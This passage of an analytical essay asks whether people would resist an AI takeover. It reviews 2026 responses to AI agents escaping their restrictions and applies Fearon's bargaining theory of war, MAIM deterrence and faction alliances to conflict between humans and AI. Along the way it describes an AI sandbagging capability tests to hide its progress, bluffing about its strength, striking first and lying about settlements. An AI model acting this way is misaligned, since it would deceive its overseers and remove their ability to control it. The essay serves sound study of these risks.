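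By early December the companies had met officials to discuss how to carry out the accord, though Trump still said that nobody could slow AI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. An independent committee that will judge whether they are keeping to the accord is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027, which is 199 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

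Very little of this counts as resistance to an AI's gain of control.

| Response | What it stopped | Does it count as resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models, for at most 11 days | The closest case, though its purpose was to make further training safe |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | One public release | Partly, since the company withheld a system that might exceed its authority |
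| Amodei's essay and the employees' letter | Nothing directly | No, but such appeals can lead to it |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Nothing so far | No |
| White House accord and Super Intelligence Force | Nothing so far | No, though they might make a later response faster |

None of the AI systems was close to taking over, and nobody had much reason to attempt more than containment, so the limited response doesn't show that people would stay passive during a takeover. The pauses are also good evidence that a developer can halt its most capable systems within days if it wants to.

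But the companies decided for themselves when the danger had passed, and they had strong commercial reasons to resume. Nobody tried to take back decisions that people had handed over to AI. The responses also dealt with break-ins, which are sudden and easy to trace, so they are much weaker evidence of how people would respond to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Would governments allow it?

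One researcher expected people to tolerate a gradual loss of control, but his opponent in the same debate asked why people who saw AI systems acquiring money and power wouldn't train competing systems that didn't take a share. The opponent also predicted that governments would find it unacceptable to build massively powerful agents very quickly outside the control of citizens or leaders. He thought people would rightly be alarmed if powerful AI systems clearly had long-term aims of their own.

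The first researcher agreed with both predictions. He expected governments to slow AI down more than he would like, but not for centuries. He thought new systems trained to compete with the old ones would be slightly misaligned too, so people would still lose control, only more slowly. His opponent thought people could probably build AI that stays under human control, and that mostly aligned systems could help improve alignment further. He compared the likely loss of influence to a single haircut, in which people lose, say, 5 per cent once and keep the rest.

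The opponent also doubted that AI systems could hold on to wealth or power without force or legal recognition. If so, a peaceful takeover would require lawmakers to vote to grant AI systems rights or property, and people could organise against that. However, people can own a company on paper while AI makes all its important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of influence, which may never come to a vote.

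The events of 2026 are weak evidence against the prediction about governments. American officials knew that AI agents had broken out of their restrictions but still endorsed self-policing. However, those agents were far less powerful than the ones he had in mind, and other governments may respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union and China to follow different paths from the United States because their institutions differ. A country that restrained AI on its own could still fall behind, as cautious states do in Christiano's scenario.

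Much therefore depends on how long governments would have to keep restricting AI. The opponent thought four years of work with extremely powerful AI could achieve a great deal. Suppose three governments have to restrain AI together, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its restrictions through any four-year period. The chance that all three keep them is about 73 per cent over four years and about 4 per cent over 40 years.

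## When would people and AI systems fight openly?

If governments can't keep restraining AI for decades, people may eventually face systems strong enough to refuse their orders. Both sides would usually do better to divide what they want than to fight over it, because war destroys part of it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight despite this. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's answer to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's, and argues that there is a significant chance of war.

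### What both sides could gain by settling

Suppose people and an AI dispute something worth 1, such as control of a country's electricity and computing power. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p. The AI loses a and people lose h by fighting, whoever wins. On average, war is worth p − a to the AI and 1 − p − h to people. Any settlement that gives the AI more than p − a but less than p + h is therefore better for both sides than war.

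If the two sides are evenly matched and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to each. Both would prefer any settlement that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning. War is worth 0.89 to the AI and −0.09 to people, so people would do better to give up everything than to fight. The AI doesn't need to attack them, but it has no reason to leave them more than 0.11. If it can make a single demand and refuse to negotiate, it will demand everything. People would then lose control without a fight, even though they understood what was happening.

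Surrender is better than fighting only if it leaves people with something they would lose by fighting. If they expected the AI to use up their food and air, even a 1 per cent chance of victory would be better than none. An AI that wanted to avoid a fight would have to leave people enough to live on, or persuade them that it would. Fearon adds that small groups sometimes fight a losing war to show that they are hard to subdue, and gives Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as an example.

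In Goldstein's slightly different version of the model, war destroys a proportion of the prize. If war destroys 20 per cent, people with a 1 per cent chance of winning can still expect 0.8 per cent of the prize from fighting, so they would refuse a settlement that left them nothing. He doesn't apply the model to AI that is vastly stronger than people, because such an AI would lose almost nothing in a war and would have little reason to bargain.

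### Misjudging the other side's strength

Settlement becomes difficult if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. Each then values war at 0.6, and no settlement can give 0.6 to both because their shares can't add up to more than 1. With losses of this size, agreement is impossible whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning is more than 0.2 above people's estimate of the AI's chance.

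Rational opponents could agree on each side's chances of winning by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about its enemy and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to be stronger than they thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

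An AI might have even more trouble proving its strength. It could describe a software flaw that would let it shut down the power grid, but engineers would then fix the flaw.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect unusually large disagreements about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons don't work on software. People can't easily inspect how an AI reaches its plans, and the AI may weigh evidence quite differently from human analysts. Some officials may also regard AI as a tool that will always obey and put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent, and so would see no reason to bargain.

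Misjudgement can also prevent a fight that people should have been willing to risk. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning but convinces people that it has a 95 per cent chance. People could have insisted on at least 0.6 of the prize, but they now think war is worth −0.05 to them, so they would give up everything rather than fight. An AI that people would probably have beaten could therefore take over without resistance if it bluffed well enough.

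### When one side is getting stronger

War can break out even if the two sides agree on their relative strength, because it may be about to change. Suppose the dispute lasts for two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. The winner of a war in the first period keeps both prizes. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 90 per cent chance in the second.

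- If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total.
- If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period it could get 0.8 by fighting, so it won't leave them more than 0.2. They get at most 1.2.

People should therefore attack at once. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 40 per cent, it could get 0.3 by fighting in the second period and might leave people as much as 0.7. Waiting could then be worth 1.7 to them. The table assumes that the AI gives people the whole first prize, and shows how they would do if it later offered them a generous share or the least they would accept.

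| AI's chance in the second period | People fight now | People wait, generous AI | People wait, ruthless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The AI would also like to avoid an early war, since it can expect only 0.2 from one. If it gave people three quarters of the prize in both periods, they would get 1.5 and it would get 0.5, so both would do better than in an early war. But in the second period the AI could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it with 0.25, and people can foresee this. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a war attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

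The smaller rise is more dangerous over a longer future than over two periods. Suppose there are ten periods and the AI's chance of winning rises from 20 to 40 per cent after the first. Fighting now is worth 7 to people. Waiting is worth 1 in the first period and between 0.5 and 0.7 in each of the other nine, or 5.5 to 7.3 in total. People should therefore wait only if they expect the AI to be generous for a long time.

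A slower rise makes peace easier. If the AI's chance of winning increases by only 3 percentage points per period, people who wait can still fight in the second period, when war will be worth about 6 to them. The AI can make up the difference by giving them 97 per cent of the first period's prize. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts continuously, but not when it shifts suddenly. In a gradual takeoff, then, an AI might keep giving people generous shares in return for not fighting, until they were too weak to demand anything. Until then, they could live comfortably and never have a good reason to fight.

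### A fast takeoff that people can see

A fast takeoff gives people a powerful reason to strike first if they can see that an AI is about to become much stronger. A fast takeoff prevents resistance only if people don't see it coming or can't act before it is over.

Suppose the officials who need 60 days to shut a system down learned from tests, 90 days in advance, that an AI's chance of defeating them would rise from 20 to 90 per cent. They would have both the motive and the time to stop it. With 5 days' notice, they would have the motive but not enough time. If the AI deliberately did badly on the tests, they would have neither the motive nor the time.

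An AI that expected people to reason this way would have a strong incentive to hide its progress, and it might attack first. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift in power makes a military response more likely because the declining side has less time to find allies or reach an agreement.

An advantage from attacking first would make peace even harder. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Suppose an AI and people are fighting over something worth 1, and war would lose each side 0.1. The AI has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if people do. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.5 to people. Peace would have to give each side at least that much, or 1.1 in total, but there is only 1 to divide.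 Hacking may create such an advantage if the attacker can disable the other side's computers before that side can respond. But Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often leaves less room for a settlement, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

As a compromise, the AI could accept limits on its growth. Fearon notes that a rising power may give up some of its new strength so that its opponent has no reason to attack. In the two-period example, the AI could avoid the war by accepting a 40 per cent cap on its chance of winning.

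Peaceful deals are difficult because many possible concessions would themselves change who is likely to win a fight. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and one that people allow to improve itself a little becomes stronger. Fearon describes a similar problem from 1939, when the Finnish government refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns thought he would use the islands to demand more, and their refusal led to a war with heavy losses.

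An off-switch may also seem impossible to divide, since an AI either has one or doesn't. In principle, the two sides could draw lots to decide whether the AI has one. This would give each side a fair chance, but the loser would still have to honour the result. The case fits Powell's (2006) argument that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of commitment.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

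Governments may have the same reason to attack each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The threat is supposed to deter every state from making the attempt.

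*My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the choice facing such rivals with the one countries faced early in the nuclear age. A country that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year has to submit or try to destroy the programme. A country that gets them first has to decide whether to use its advantage before the enemy catches up. If the United States were about to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider striking American data centres. The best outcome would be a deal, perhaps for a joint international project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others.

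*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence remains stable only if rivals can easily see and sabotage each other's AI projects. Both conditions probably hold while training the most advanced models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. The projects' security would also have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough to let rival governments spy on and sabotage the projects.

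AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also objects that rivals' progress is hard to observe. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the threat works only if other states can detect some level of progress and intervene in time to prevent AI smarter than people. If software improvements alone could take a project from that level to superintelligence in a few weeks, rivals might detect the danger but not have time to stop it.

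A threat of sabotage might also fail to deter. Suppose a government thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its project hidden, and that success would be worth ten times what it would lose to sabotage. If the loss from sabotage is counted as 1, its expected gain is 3 and its expected loss is 0.7, so it goes ahead. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the standoff makes miscalculation more likely and has no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy).

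Defenders of MAIM reply that states will have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the only state with superintelligence might develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so other states could treat building superintelligence as an act of war. This is a convincing reason to expect threats and perhaps attacks, but a weaker reason to expect stability, since the incentive to attack exists even if deterrence fails.

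A government's attack on a rival's data centre might stop a misaligned AI even if the attacker was worried only about the rival. But the attack could also help the AI, because the rival might respond by moving its models to hidden sites, dropping slow safety checks and putting its AI in charge of defence. If the AI had already escaped, the two governments could exhaust themselves fighting each other.

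### Alliances with AI factions

In a world with several AI factions, people might find allies among them. Alexander compares people in such a world with Native Americans facing rival European powers. Native leaders understood that Europeans threatened their independence, but often invited them into local disputes. A leader who was losing a war might offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his opponent would then turn to the French. Each alliance made sense to the leader who made it, but together they helped Europeans take over the continent. Governments might likewise give their AI systems more power to keep up with one another, even if everybody could see that this was leading to an AI takeover.

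People's usefulness as allies depends on how much strength they have left. Suppose people have 20 per cent of military strength, one AI faction has 45 per cent and another has 35 per cent. The weaker faction can win with human help, so it has a reason to offer people good terms. If people's share falls to 4 per cent while the factions have 53 and 43, the weaker faction loses even with human help. The factions could also unite against people at any point, for instance by agreeing to divide the Earth, as they do in Critch's Flash Economy.

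Even if people help one AI faction defeat another, the winner may break its promises to them because it no longer needs their help. In the 1783 peace treaty that ended the American Revolutionary War, Britain ceded its Native allies' land to the United States without consulting them.

Alexander gives three reasons why Native Americans still have some land and rights despite losing these conflicts. Enough people of European descent came to think that taking everything was wrong. Native Americans could still do enough damage that seizing the little they had wasn't worth it. Other minorities also have reason to defend the laws that protect Native Americans, since a government that could strip one group of its rights might do the same to them.

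The first reason might not apply to misaligned AI at all. The second would protect people for a while. In the bargaining model, even people who were certain to lose could keep a share as large as the AI side's losses from defeating them. If the AI side would lose 0.1 in a war, it would rather let people keep any share up to 0.1 than fight. But as AI took over power plants, factories and weapons, people would be able to do less damage. If the AI side's losses fell to 0.01, people could expect to keep at most 0.01.

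The third reason is the least predictable. AI factions that relied on common laws might avoid taking people's property because that would set a precedent for taking each other's. However, they might consider people so different from themselves that no faction would feel threatened. Kokotajlo sees only about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI systems will control most of the economy but find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy, with people still protected by law. A faction that shared some human values would make this outcome more likely.

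### Keeping a war limited

If fighting does start, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein describes a choice between limited and total war with these payoffs:

| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a limited war | 0.4 each | People 0, AI 0.3 |
| People fight a total war | People 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Human enemies often manage to hold back by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline, a national border, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. They respect these boundaries partly because each side has its own cities and civilians to protect.

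Goldstein fears that people and AI would share few such boundaries. An AI side may have no civilians or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent that they could offer not to attack in return for the safety of their own cities. The AI's data centres may also be inside those cities. A limited dispute over one company's systems could therefore escalate quickly, and people who had been willing to settle might have to fight for survival.

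Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war. Better tests of AI capability, more research into how AI systems work, and war games could reduce misjudgement. Limits on how quickly AI improves, including a ban on AI that improves itself, could prevent sudden shifts in power. People could create shared boundaries by separating civilian AI systems from military ones or by giving AI a territory of its own, perhaps in Antarctica. They could also trade with AI systems and give them property rights, so that both sides would lose more by fighting. He also suggests letting AI systems become citizens of democracies or form a democratic state, because democracies almost never go to war with each other.

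Some of these remedies could make other causes of war worse. Better tests would reduce disagreement about present strength, but they might show people that an AI was about to overtake them, which would give them a reason to attack. Land and property would give AI systems something to lose but also resources to fight with. Competing companies and governments find limits on growth the hardest remedy to accept, but such limits seem safer because they remove the reason for a preventive attack and leave people stronger in later negotiations.

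People could avoid war with AI systems and still lose control, because a settlement that left them with 1 per cent of the world's resources could be stable. To keep people in control, Goldstein's remedies would have to preserve their bargaining power as well as prevent war.

### When the opponents are not like states

Fearon's model treats each side as a single rational actor, which may be wrong for both. Some AI systems might accept a settlement while others kept fighting, and the AI that negotiated might have no authority over the rest. Goldstein answers the objection that AI systems couldn't fight a war without a government by arguing that scattered systems could fight as guerrillas, or rebel inside a state too weak to suppress them. But settlement looks less likely in such a war, because people would have to make peace with many opponents separately.

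People wouldn't act as one side either. A few leaders or companies might gain from a war that did humanity great harm, and negotiators might accept a settlement that suited them but was terrible for most people. In the Production Web story, governments refuse to fight partly because so many of their citizens depend on the automated companies.

People would also find it hard to estimate how much an AI would lose in a war. A country's leaders normally want to survive and keep their territory, but an AI might not care if people destroyed it, as long as another copy or a successor continued its work. Bombing a data centre would then deter it less than people expected. People would have to threaten something the AI valued, but they might not know what that was.

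The greatest obstacle to a settlement may be that neither side can be sure the other will keep its promises. An AI might sincerely accept a settlement, then have different goals after its developers retrain it a few months later. It might also be lying, and people currently have no reliable way to find out. The AI would have similar doubts about people, because their next government could repeal any law that protected it. Countries that distrust each other can at least judge promises by decades of past behavior, but an AI system may be only a few months old.
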